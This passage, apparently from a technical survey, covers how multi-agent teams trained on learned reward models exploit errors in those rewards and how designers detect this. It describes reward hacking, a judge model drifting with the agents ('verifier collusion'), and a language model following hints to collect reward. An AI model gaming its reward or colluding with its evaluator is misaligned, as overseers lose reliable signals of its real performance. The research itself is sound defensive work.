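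An ensemble protects less well in large teams, even if its models' errors are independent. The chance that five such models all overrate a given joint action by more than σ is about 1 in 10,000. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, so probably none of them is overrated that much by all five models. Ten agents have almost 9.8 million, and all five models would overrate about 980 of them by that much. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* gives some related evidence from value estimates, where using the lower of two estimates, a standard remedy, did not fix the severe overestimation in teams.

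An ensemble did not do well either in a recent test with a single language model. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the ensemble improved the true return only slightly over the reference policy. Their own method did better in the worst case.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng assume only that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of c over the situations a reference policy visits. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across all rewards that fit this assumption.

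To see how this works, scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every possible true reward then equals c·r̂ + √(1 − c²)·u, where u is an unknown part that has no correlation with r̂. The worst u is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy does. This gives a worst-case return of

c · E[r̂] − √(1 − c²) · √( χ² − E[r̂]² )

Here E[r̂] is the average learned reward under the new policy. The divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy, where L is how often the new policy takes a given action in a given state, divided by how often the reference policy does.

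Agent 2 in the KL example shows the effect. Under its reference policy, the faulty model has a correlation of 0.96 with the true payoffs, even though it is wrong by 12 about column 3, because that column comes up only 5% of the time. Always playing column 3 gives χ² = 1/0.05 − 1 = 19, and always playing column 1 gives 0.11. In payoff units, the worst case is 0 for column 3 and 9.7 for column 1, so the method selects column 1, as it would for any assumed correlation below 0.9996. It would also reject column 3 if that column really were worth 12.

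The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a grid world and language-model training, with one policy per task. Its worst-case returns were better than those of an earlier method that penalises a similar divergence, and its returns under the true reward were competitive. The worst-case result is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the method optimises worst-case return. More convincingly, when the researchers drew 1,000 plausible rewards at random in the traffic and pandemic tasks, the method's returns were higher on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

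In practice, designers don't know the correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features is less cautious, but it lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

The method is even more cautious with a team. In a one-step game with independent agents, the team's 1 + χ² is the product of the agents' individual values of 1 + χ², so the divergences compound instead of adding. Four agents with χ² = 1 each have a joint χ² of 15. If the reference team never takes a joint action, the worst case for that action has no lower limit, so the agents can never try it, however good it might be.

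Dann and colleagues propose improving the model itself where a policy could exploit it. Their method for simulators alternates between finding the policy whose return the simulator predicts least accurately and correcting the simulator with data from that policy. In single-agent control tasks, this cut prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They argue that the approach extends to learned rewards. For a team, the designers would search for the joint policy whose return the model is most likely to overestimate and ask judges about games played with it.

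## Updating the reward while the agents learn

Asking judges about new games helps only if the designers then refit the reward model. Refitting adds judgements of behaviour that did not exist when the judges gave their first labels. But it also changes the reward during training, so each agent has to adapt to a changing goal as well as to changing teammates.

The climbing game shows both effects if we start with the faulty reward model that gives 12 to row 1 with column 3. Once the agents exploit the error, judges see many rounds with that joint action, and the refitted model gives it the correct reward of 0. What the agents do next depends on who reacts first. If agent 2 does, it moves to column 1 and the team gets 11. If agent 1 does, it moves to row 2, agent 2 moves to column 2, and the team ends up with 7. If both switch to their best responses at once, they play row 2 with column 1 and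 then alternate between the two cells worth −30.

### The loop

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, three processes run at the same time: the agent plays, people compare clips of its play, and the reward model learns from all the comparisons so far. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, put these processes in a fixed order and add a step for old data. Their method trains one agent, but it carries over to a team if joint actions replace actions:

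1. The agents play with their current policies, and the algorithm stores every step.
2. At set intervals, the algorithm picks pairs of segments from the stored games.
3. A judge says which segment in each pair is better.
4. The algorithm refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. It relabels the stored steps, replacing every old reward with the new model's output.
6. The agents continue training on stored and new steps until the next round of questions.

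The first clips are hard for people to judge because the agents are still acting at random. Lee and colleagues therefore first train the agent without a reward model, giving it a larger bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Two cooks could earn this bonus just by standing in many different places, so a team may need demonstrations or a bonus for events such as filling a pot.

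For step 2, the algorithm can choose pairs at random, or it can choose those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees or those with a predicted preference close to 50%. Disagreement is a crude guide, and Christiano and colleagues found that using it to choose pairs made performance worse in some tasks.

Comparing clips can take modest human effort. In the single-agent experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", clips lasted one or two seconds, people took three to five seconds per comparison, and a task required between 30 minutes and five hours of labelling. The paper reports that collecting comparisons during training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

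### Why old value estimates become wrong

Suppose refitting the reward model adds 0.1 to every reward, so the average reward per step rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the average long-run value of a state rises from 0.5/0.01 = 50 to 0.6/0.01 = 60. Every old value estimate is now 10 too low, although the agents have no reason to act differently.

Q-learning corrects this slowly because its targets contain the old estimates. Even if every estimate moves all the way to its target, the first pass gives only 0.6 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.1. Each pass removes 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes 69 passes and removing 95% of it takes about 300. Meanwhile, an action with a newly updated estimate can overtake one whose true value is higher by less than 0.1. One agent then switches to the worse action, and its teammates adapt to the switch.

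Actor-critic methods have a similar problem. If a reward update raises the return from 50 to 60 but the critic still predicts 50, every action seems to have an advantage of 10, and the policy update reinforces whatever the agents did. GRPO and MAGRPO avoid this when the same reward model scores the whole group, because subtracting the group's average removes a constant shift in the reward.

### Standardising and relabelling

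Christiano and colleagues rescale the model's rewards to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation, because the comparisons don't determine whether a constant is added to the reward at every step. After rescaling, averages of 0.5 and 0.6 both become 0, and the estimates stay valid.

Standardisation also hides progress, since the average stays at zero however good the team becomes. Designers can track progress by scoring a fixed set of recorded games alongside new ones, without rescaling the two sets separately. If games can end early, subtracting the mean may also make ordinary steps negative and give the agents a reason to finish quickly. When the reward is a sum of individual reward models, as in Mu and colleagues' work, designers should standardise the total, because standardising each part would give every agent's reward the same spread, regardless of how much that agent's behaviour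 matters to the team.

Rescaling cannot correct old rewards when the refit changes which behaviour the reward model scores higher. Suppose the new model gives two actions the same reward of 0.6, but most stored examples of the first action carry an old reward of 0.5. The agent will prefer the second action only because its examples are more recent. Christiano and colleagues avoided outdated rewards by using policy gradient methods, which learn from recent games but need many of them. Lee and colleagues report that relabelling stored experience with the new model let them reuse all of it, which greatly reduced the practice and human feedback their agents needed.

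Relabelling stored transitions updates their rewards, but the teammates' actions in them still come from old policies. A critic that takes the joint action as input, like MADDPG's, can learn from these transitions anyway.

When agents learn from recordings, repeatedly fitting values to a changing reward can make training collapse. To avoid this, *Dual-Force* (2025) computes a description of the current reward from the rewards of a random sample of states, and gives it to the value function as an extra input. The value function can then treat a changed reward as another task from the family it was trained on. To describe a team's reward, the sample would have to include joint actions as well as states.

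### How often to refit

If designers refit the reward before the agents' value estimates can adjust to the last change, the agents always train on stale estimates, but refitting too rarely gives them time to exploit each error in the reward. *RLAF* (2025), which trains single agents, recommends fitting the reward once for tasks with a constant reward structure and refitting it repeatedly where the first preferences were incomplete. The first preferences for a team will usually be incomplete, because agents seldom produce examples of good coordination early in training.

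*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated refitting of the learned reward, using a trusted reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy in each round was most robust, although it limited the policy's improvement. A team might gain more from restarting than a single model would. Agents that have settled at 7 in the climbing game will stay there even after a perfect refit, but restarting gives them another chance to reach 11.

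Designers can also let the reward change gradually. After each refit they move the training reward r̄ only a small part of the way towards the new model r̂:

r̄ ← r̄ + τ( r̂ − r̄ )

With τ = 0.01, the jump from 0.5 to 0.6 starts as a change of 0.001, which moves the long-run value by 0.1 instead of 10. In the climbing game, the wrong entry of 12 falls below 11 after 9 such updates, and agent 2 then prefers column 1. Agent 1 has no reason to leave row 1 until the entry falls below 6, after 69 updates. If the agents respond between those two points, they reach 11, but the team earns nothing until they do. An abrupt correction could instead send them both to −30. These results depend on which entry was wrong.

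The evidence for updating the reward slowly is mixed. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training single language models without known answers. TTRL rewards a model for agreeing with its own current majority answer, while Co-rewarding-II takes the answer from a slowly updated copy of the model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Co-rewarding-II scored 1.7 and 1.3 points lower than TTRL with two smaller models, and 0.9 and 0.5 points higher with two larger ones.

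### Written feedback in phases

A reward can be revised using comments as well as comparisons. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pauses training up to five times so that a person can watch recordings of the team and comment in ordinary language. It aims to learn from comments of mixed quality, even when some are useless. In its version of Overcooked, three agents prepare salads, each seeing only a five-by-five area around itself. A correct salad earns 200 points and a wrong delivery loses 50. Between pauses, the team plays 5,000 games of up to 200 steps.

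A language model divides each comment into instructions for particular agents and turns them into reward functions by filling in templates. For example, "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" becomes a penalty equal to that agent's distance from the onion. Each agent trains on a weighted sum of its reward functions, and older functions gradually lose weight. The newest one gains weight if the team's score on the original task has risen since the last comment, and loses weight otherwise.

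The distance template could mislead an agent without the task reward, because carrying the onion around forever keeps the penalty at zero. A safer form would pay for progress towards the onion and charge for moving away:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is minus the distance. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that adding such a term to one or more agents' rewards leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

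M3HF scored higher than IPPO, MAPPO and a method designed for this environment in all six combinations of kitchen and recipe, with three runs of each. The table gives average returns for the harder recipe in a divided kitchen.

| Use of the comments | Return |
|---|---|
| One comment, at the start | 43.1 |
| Several comments, without the language model's parsing | 45.3 |
| Several comments, parsed, with no adjustment for performance | 68.7 |
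| Full method | 102.7 |

The first row differs from the last in both the timing and the number of comments, so the gain may come partly from more feedback. The paper also compares M3HF with hand-written bonuses on the same task, and there it reports a return of 164.8 for M3HF and 94.9 for the best bonus, which rewarded picking up or chopping any ingredient. M3HF's lead over this simple bonus is therefore either 70 points or 8, depending on which M3HF result is used, and 8 points is within the variation between runs.

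When Wang and colleagues supplied useless comments, such as "Nothing to improve" for a badly coordinated team, the agents did only slightly worse than plain IPPO. They also proved that harmful comments can reduce performance by no more than a fixed amount in total, provided that training converges and performance estimates are accurate. In practice, the adjustment can count ordinary learning as evidence of good advice, since a team often improves with practice whatever the person said. Training a second copy of the team without the new reward would show how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

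The adjustment also needs the original task score, which is missing in the cases where people most need a learned reward. Without that score, judges could compare games from before and after each comment.

### Rewards trained against the agents

When the reward is learned from demonstrations instead of comments, it can change at every update. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) introduced MA-GAIL, which gives each agent a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability Dᵢ(s, aᵢ) that a step came from the expert team. The discriminators learn to distinguish the experts' steps from the agents' steps, while the agents learn to act in ways that the discriminators classify as expert.

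The reward is informative only while the agents are still different from the experts. If both visit the same states, the best discriminator gives

log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ) = log π_E(aᵢ | s) − log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)

where π_E is the expert's policy. Suppose the experts always play row 1 with column 1. When agent 1 plays row 1 only 20% of the time, that action earns log 5, or 1.61. At 80% it earns 0.22, and at 100% it earns nothing.

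This changing reward avoids the usual trap in the climbing game, because agent 1 gets a higher reward for row 1 even while agent 2 plays column 3. But separate discriminators, like separate KL penalties, can miss mismatches between the agents' actions. A discriminator that takes the joint action as input would detect them.

In a task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, MA-GAIL with one shared reward matched the experts with 200 demonstrations, while plain imitation still fell far short with 400. MA-GAIL also adapted better to a changed environment. When two-legged walkers had to carry a plank over bumpy ground after ten demonstrations on flat ground with heavier weights, they failed 26.2% of the time with MA-GAIL and 39.8% with plain imitation.

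Song and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind MA-GAIL has to assume that only one Nash equilibrium has the greatest randomness under the recovered rewards. In the climbing game, the true payoffs explain why experts choose the joint action with a payoff of 11, but a new team trained on those payoffs may settle on the one with a payoff of 7. The assumption therefore matters most when designers freeze the recovered reward and use it to train another team.

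Yu and colleagues use a different equilibrium in their method, MA-AIRL. The agents take turns, and each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λr), given the others' current actions. Their choices range from nearly random when λ is small to nearly best responses when it is large. The 2021 survey *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that this randomness allows for demonstrators who make mistakes. If the agents keep taking turns, their joint actions have a unique long-run distribution. In a one-step game with a shared reward, the probability of each joint action under this distribution is proportional to exp(λr).

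For the climbing game with λ = 1, this puts 97% of the probability on the cell worth 11 and less than 2% on the cell worth 7. The assumption thus removes the problem of several equilibria by supposing that the experts have had time to leave the worse one, which would take about 800 rounds of turns on average from the cell worth 7. If real experts are stuck at 7, their failure to coordinate counts in the model as evidence that 7 is the better cell. The practical algorithm fits only each agent's choice given the others' actions, so demonstrations that never leave the cell worth 7 give no information about the one worth 11.

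MA-AIRL also changes the discriminator so that a reward remains when the agents match the experts:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / ( exp(fᵢ) + πᵢ(aᵢ | s) )

When Dᵢ settles at one half, fᵢ equals the log-probability of the action rather than zero. A separate potential term in fᵢ accounts for reward shaping, so the rest of fᵢ estimates the reward itself.

In a task where three agents must reach three landmarks, MA-AIRL achieved a return of −47.5 and MA-GAIL −52.8 with 200 demonstrations each, compared with −43.2 for the experts. The correlation between MA-GAIL's reward and the true reward started high but fell sharply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. MA-AIRL is therefore the better choice for designers who want to keep the learned reward, though they could instead save MA-GAIL's discriminators before training ends. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes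 later versions of both methods, including one that uses attention to handle more agents.

### Judges that drift with the agents

A reward can also change because the judge is a model that someone updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes one form of this, called "verifier collusion", in which a judge from the same model family as the agents drifts with them until its reward carries no information. A frozen judge cannot drift, but it can share the agents' mistakes from the start. The risk of drifting together is greatest when designers use each new version of a model as both agent and judge, or retrain the judge on the team's own answers.

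According to the survey, most remedies only detect the problem. Designers can test each new judge on cases with trusted labels, adding recent cases so that the test covers the team's current behaviour. A stronger remedy is to train the judge on a signal from outside the model family. CriticLean, for example, trains a critic on the verdicts of the proof checker Lean, but few team tasks have such a formal check.

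### Rewards from peers

Co-RL trains two language models with separate weights, using each model's answers to reward the other. Each model writes 12 answers to a question without a known solution. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's majority answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates both models. The models never work on a joint answer, so they cooperate only during training. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both models to always give the same answer, whatever it is, as in the matching game.

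Yang and colleagues prove when the models will agree on the right answer. Let p_A and p_B be their chances of answering a question correctly, and treat all wrong answers as one. A model that learns from its own majority becomes always right if it starts above ½ and always wrong if it starts below. Two models that learn from each other both become right if

p_A + p_B > 1

and both become wrong if the sum is below 1. The boundary follows from symmetry. If p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, B's vote pulls A down exactly as fast as A's vote pulls B up, so the sum stays at 1.

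In the paper's example, one model has a 90% chance of answering correctly and the other 20%, with the roles reversed on half of the questions. If the models learn alone, each ends up right on half of the questions, but if they learn together, both end up right on all of them. With chances of 80% and 10%, learning alone still gives 50%, but learning together gives 0%. According to the theorem, learning together enlarges the region where both models fail as well as the region where both succeed. Peer rewards therefore need models that are right more often than wrong on average, although real wrong answers are often scattered, which makes it easier for the right answer to win a vote.

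Diversity is supposed to prevent collapse by keeping the models from rewarding the same mistakes. If each model's majority answer is wrong on 30% of questions, both are wrong on 9% when their errors are independent and on 30% when their errors are identical. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29–31% of problems when the two came from different families, and on 19–25% when they were copies of the same model. The full version, Co-RL+, pairs models from different families and gives one of them rephrased questions. The table shows average accuracy (%) over seven benchmarks.

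| Model | Untrained | Own majority (TTRL) | Peer's majority (Co-RL+) | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The models trained only on mathematics, but the averages also include code and science. On the three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with known answers than with Co-RL+. Co-RL's clearest advantage over TTRL is stability. By the end of training, TTRL had collapsed on the two larger models, which scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL.

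At the end of training, pairs from the same family agreed on 79.8% of problems, pairs from different families on 68.4%, and Co-RL+ pairs on 60.4%. Runs with less agreement improved more over TTRL, with a correlation of 0.88 across twelve runs. Disagreement alone cannot explain the improvement, because a partner that answered at random would disagree often but provide no useful training signal. Training also makes the two models more alike, since each learns to reproduce the other's majority answer.

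Research on single models suggests that keeping answers varied is not enough to ensure accuracy. In a small network, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that a bonus against favouring particular answers prevented collapse but did not rescue accuracy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions until it gave mostly the same letter. In some settings, a bonus that kept a varied model from collapsing could not restore variety in one that had already collapsed. Designers should therefore respond as soon as variety starts to fall, and check accuracy separately on questions with known answers.

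### Assistance games

All these methods replace one reward estimate with another. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot instead tracks its uncertainty about the reward while it acts. The robot and a person share the person's reward, but only the person observes its parameters θ. This makes the game a Dec-POMDP whose state includes θ. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes its own method as a special case where the person can act only by stating preferences.

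The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it after each human action a_H:

P(θ | a_H, s) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) · P(θ)

Suppose a cook wants either tomato or onion soup, and the robot assigns each a probability of 50%. Making the right soup gives a reward of 20, making the wrong one gives −20, and asking the cook first reduces the reward by 2. The robot's model assumes that a cook picks up the ingredient for the desired soup 90% of the time. At first, guessing has an expected reward of 0 and asking has one of 18. After the cook picks up one tomato, making tomato soup has an expected reward of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, so the robot should still ask. After a second tomato, the probability that the cook wants tomato soup is 98.8% and the expected reward for making it is 19.5, so the robot should start cooking.

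This approach solves the problem of the moving goal because the true reward stays fixed and the robot's policy takes its current beliefs about that reward as an input, so new evidence does not make its value estimates wrong. The robot also has a reason to ask or wait when a mistake would be serious. Planning is computationally difficult because the robot must account for everything it might learn. AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helps people build structures in Minecraft, uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward, and a tree search to plan with those predictions.

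The approach assumes that the person has a stable reward, knows it, and acts on it in the way the robot's model predicts. If the cook picks up two tomatoes only because they are closer, that choice is not evidence of which soup the cook wants. The robot still expects an average reward of 19.5 from making tomato soup, while the real average is 0. More observations of this kind only make the robot more confident that the cook wants tomato soup. The optimal solution may also rely on the person using actions as signals that nobody has explained to them.

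There may be no single θ to infer when there are several people. Robots can also differ in their beliefs about θ. For example, a robot that saw both tomatoes would start the soup while another that saw neither was still waiting to ask.

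## Testing the trained team

A rising learned return is weak evidence that the team is performing well, because the agents are trained to raise it. In the climbing game with one overrated cell, the learned return kept rising as the KL penalty weakened, while the true return fell to zero. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that genuine and exploitative answers from a language model can both earn a high learned reward. Designers therefore need evidence from outside the reward model to tell the two apart.

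### Comparing checkpoints

The designers save the joint policy at several points in training and let each saved version, or checkpoint, play new games. They then compare each checkpoint's learned return with some measure of its true return. The same reward model has to score all the checkpoints, because refitting the model changes the scale of its rewards.

The true measure can be a trusted score that the designers withhold from training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) has an example with multiple-choice questions, some of which contain a hint. The training reward goes to the hinted answer when there is a hint and to the correct answer otherwise, while the true reward always goes to the correct answer. The two rewards are otherwise identical, so any gap between them comes from following hints.

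Where no such score exists, people can compare new games played by the checkpoint with games played by a fixed reference team, without knowing which team played which game. Suppose they prefer the checkpoint in 116 of 200 comparisons, or 58%. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/200) = 0.035, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 51% to 65%. The checkpoint is probably better than the reference team, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, since the difference in return could be from 0.05 to 0.61 under the Bradley–Terry model.

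Finding the point where the true return starts to fall takes more data. If the next checkpoint wins 52% of its 200 comparisons with the reference team, down from 58%, the 6-point drop has a margin of error of almost 10 points. Judges should compare the two checkpoints directly, which would take about 1,000 comparisons for a margin of 3 points. The best of ten checkpoints will also look better than it is, because its high score is partly luck, so the designers should test it again on new games.

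### Retraining one agent

Comparing checkpoints shows whether the team is improving, but not whether one agent could still do better by changing only its own policy. To test that, the designers freeze every other agent and train a new policy for agent i. Any standard single-agent algorithm will work, but the new policy needs memory if the agent has only partial observations. The designers run the test once with the learned reward and once with the true one. If the true reward exists only as human judgment, the designers can train several candidate policies and ask judges whether the team plays better with any of them.

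The climbing game has an example of each of the four possible outcomes. In the two middle rows, the reward model gives row 2 with column 3 a reward of 8 instead of 6.

| Gain under learned reward? | Gain under true reward? | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Row 2, column 2, correct model | An equilibrium under both rewards, though perhaps not the team optimum |
| Yes | No | Row 2, column 2, faulty model | More training would exploit an error in the reward |
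| No | Yes | Row 2, column 3, faulty model | The team has settled on an error in the reward |
| Yes | Yes | Row 3, column 3, correct model | Training stopped too early, or the algorithm is stuck |

The two middle rows come from the same error, before and after the agents find it. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) explains the third row by splitting the true gain into three parts. Agent 2 gains nothing under the learned reward, because its best response and its current play both score 8. Its best response under the true reward is worth 7, 1 less than the best-response score under the learned reward, and the learned reward overrates its current play by 2. The true gain is therefore 0 − 1 + 2 = 1.

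If the search finds a gain that holds up in new games, the team is not at an equilibrium. Finding no gain is only weak evidence that the team is at one, because the new policy may have failed to learn the best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simplified form of two-player poker, where it is possible to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win. Against a player that always calls, the learned response found only 69% of the possible gain, while an older method based on a short search found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned response found 99% and the older method only 65%. Both opponents were very weak, and a subtle flaw in a well-trained team may be harder to find.

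Using several kinds of search is therefore safer. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains one response with REINFORCE and one with PPO, derives a third from estimated values, and reports the largest gain over 1,000 test games. The paper calls this result a lower bound on the true gain. But picking the largest of three noisy estimates pushes the figure up, so designers should measure the winning policy again in games that weren't used to choose it.

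Repeating the test during training also helps. For an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that a trained opponent won about 1.0 units per round against an early checkpoint and about 0.25 against later ones. This decline under the same search is better evidence that the agent became harder to exploit than a single low result at the end of training would be.

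Some teams play too slowly for thousands of test games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) had this problem with an agent that searches before every move, and instead trained an opponent against a fast imitation of the agent. The opponent scored at least 42% against the imitation, but the original is almost certainly harder to exploit, according to the paper. A weakness found in a copy therefore needs checking in the real team. Designers who trained a team by imitation also can't rely on the imitation error instead of searching for weaknesses. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that even the smallest deviation gain compatible with a given error is intractable to compute, including in a fully known game.

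The designers should report the gain for each agent separately. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines exploitability as the average gain over all agents, and with ten agents an average of 1 could mean that one agent can gain 10 and the others nothing. But testing agents one at a time will not show that a team scoring 7 could score 11. To find that out, the designers have to retrain two agents together or train new teams from scratch.

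### Pairing agents from separate runs

If the designers train several teams with different random seeds, they can also exchange agents between them. For two-agent teams π and π′, the cross-play return is

XP(π, π′) = ½ [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ]

and the self-play return is J(π) as usual. A team at 11 and a team at 7 in the climbing game have an average self-play return of 9, but their cross-play return is −30, because each mixed pair lands on a mismatch.

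Agents from equally good teams can also fail when paired with each other. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents each earn 2 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, −2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2, and 1 if either chooses action 3. A team trained by self-play learns to match on action 1 or action 2. Half of the other teams will have learned the other action, so agents paired with strangers earn 0 on average, when choosing action 3 would earn them 1.

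The same thing happened on a larger scale in Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. Two-player teams trained with independent PPO scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Four-player teams scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues then increased the bonus for keeping action choices random from 0.01 to 0.05, and had each agent take its most probable action after training. With these changes, four-player teams scored 24.34 in self-play and 24.10 in cross-play. But in Yokai, another card game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn.

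Low cross-play scores are a problem when designers plan to update agents separately or add a person to the team, but not if the same agents will always work together. High scores don't prove that the learned reward is right, because all the runs may have learned to exploit the same error in it. Designers should therefore measure cross-play by true return and include teams trained on separately fitted reward models.

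Larger teams allow more combinations of familiar and unfamiliar partners. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Overcooked to five players and combines a group of agents that trained together with a group of strangers. The agents have to coordinate both within their own group and with the other group, and agents trained for this balanced the two better than self-play agents did.

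### Playing with people

The best-known method for preparing agents to work with strangers is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds, and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. They froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. The partners had different conventions because of the seeds and different levels of skill because of the checkpoints. When the earlier checkpoints were left out of training, the new agent's deliveries with a model of a human player fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

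In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with changing partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to every other type of agent. Two of the other types delivered about the same amount of soup, yet people clearly preferred the one trained with a model of human play, which the scores alone would not have shown. The method assumes a known and fixed reward, as Strouse and colleagues acknowledge, so these results don't show how well it works with a learned one.

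More recent tests are less favourable to Fictitious Co-Play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human Hanabi players from more than 100,000 recorded games. Researchers must register before they test an agent, and then get one attempt of 1,000 games, so they cannot tune against the stand-ins. In two-player games, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 14.01, compared with 10.16 for self-play and 21.04 for off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, so another seed might have done better. Averages can also mislead, because a team that makes three mistakes scores 0. Another method had a mean of 13.91 but a median of 19, which suggests that it usually played well and sometimes failed completely.

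Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchens as well as the partners used in training. They train self-play agents in randomly generated Overcooked kitchens, then use those agents and their earlier checkpoints as partners for a new agent. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In their study, 73 people played one game with each of six methods, in random order. The new method earned a significantly higher return than the other five, including Fictitious Co-Play, even though it had never trained in the two test kitchens and most of the others had. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The study covers only two kitchens, and each person played in only one.

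Both studies paired one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes teams of two people and one agent, but it has 30 participants in total, so it can detect only large differences.

None of these agents learned its reward from people. An agent that did is the subject of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022). It carries out spoken-style requests in a simulated house, such as putting one object next to another. People watched recordings and marked moments of progress or failure, and the researchers fitted a reward model to about five million of these marks. They then evaluated the agent in stages:

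1. The learned reward rose during training, on new episodes as well as on those used for training.
2. On six scripted tasks that never served as a reward, the agent beat one trained only by imitation. It succeeded about twice as often at placing objects.
3. The researchers took 162 difficult scenarios from earlier sessions and had each agent continue every scenario ten times. People judged the results, and again favoured the agent trained on the learned reward.
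4. People gave the agent instructions in live five-minute sessions and judged its success. It succeeded 89% of the time, which is 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures).

In the live sessions, a person could react to what the agent did, which wasn't possible during training because the program replayed recorded instructions. Agents trained directly on the scripted scores did well on the scripted tasks but badly in the scenarios that people judged. A score withheld from training is still a useful check, but a good result on it doesn't guarantee that people will be satisfied.

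### Removing one agent

A team can score well while one member does nothing, as happened with some teams of language models. To find such an agent, the designers make each agent in turn stand still, or replace it with a random policy or an early checkpoint, and measure how much the true return falls. In a team of language models, they can replace an agent's messages with blank ones. In the Overcooked layout Forced Coordination, removing either cook reduces the return to zero, but in Cramped Room one cook can make soup alone. If the return there rises when one cook stands aside, the cook who stood aside was getting in the way.

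An agent can be useful even if removing it barely lowers the team's performance. If two cooks can each cover for the other, the team does nearly as well without either one but fails without both, so designers should also remove agents in pairs. A large drop in performance can overstate an agent's value, because its teammates never learned to work without it. Retraining the remaining agents for a while shows how much of the loss they can recover.

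Counting what each member does is quicker, but the counts are easier to misread. In an Overcooked study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes themselves instead of filling the pots, with no visible effect on the team's score. Counting only deliveries would make the AI seem to contribute little, even though the team also needs someone to fill the pots.

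### Seeds and confidence intervals

Two hundred comparisons of one trained team provide little evidence about the method that produced it. The designers need several training runs to judge the method, and the number of runs limits the precision however many games each team plays. If the returns of the runs have a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% interval for their mean extends 2.5s on either side with three runs and 0.7s with ten. In their human study, Zhang, Liang and colleagues gave each participant an agent drawn at random from eight training runs, so no method's result depended on one unusually good run.

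An average can also hide groups of runs with different results. If three of ten runs in the climbing game reach 11 and the rest reach 7, the mean is 8.2, a return that no run achieved. Their average cross-play return is −10, because almost half of the possible pairs are mismatched. Designers should report the return of every run and the full table of cross-play returns.

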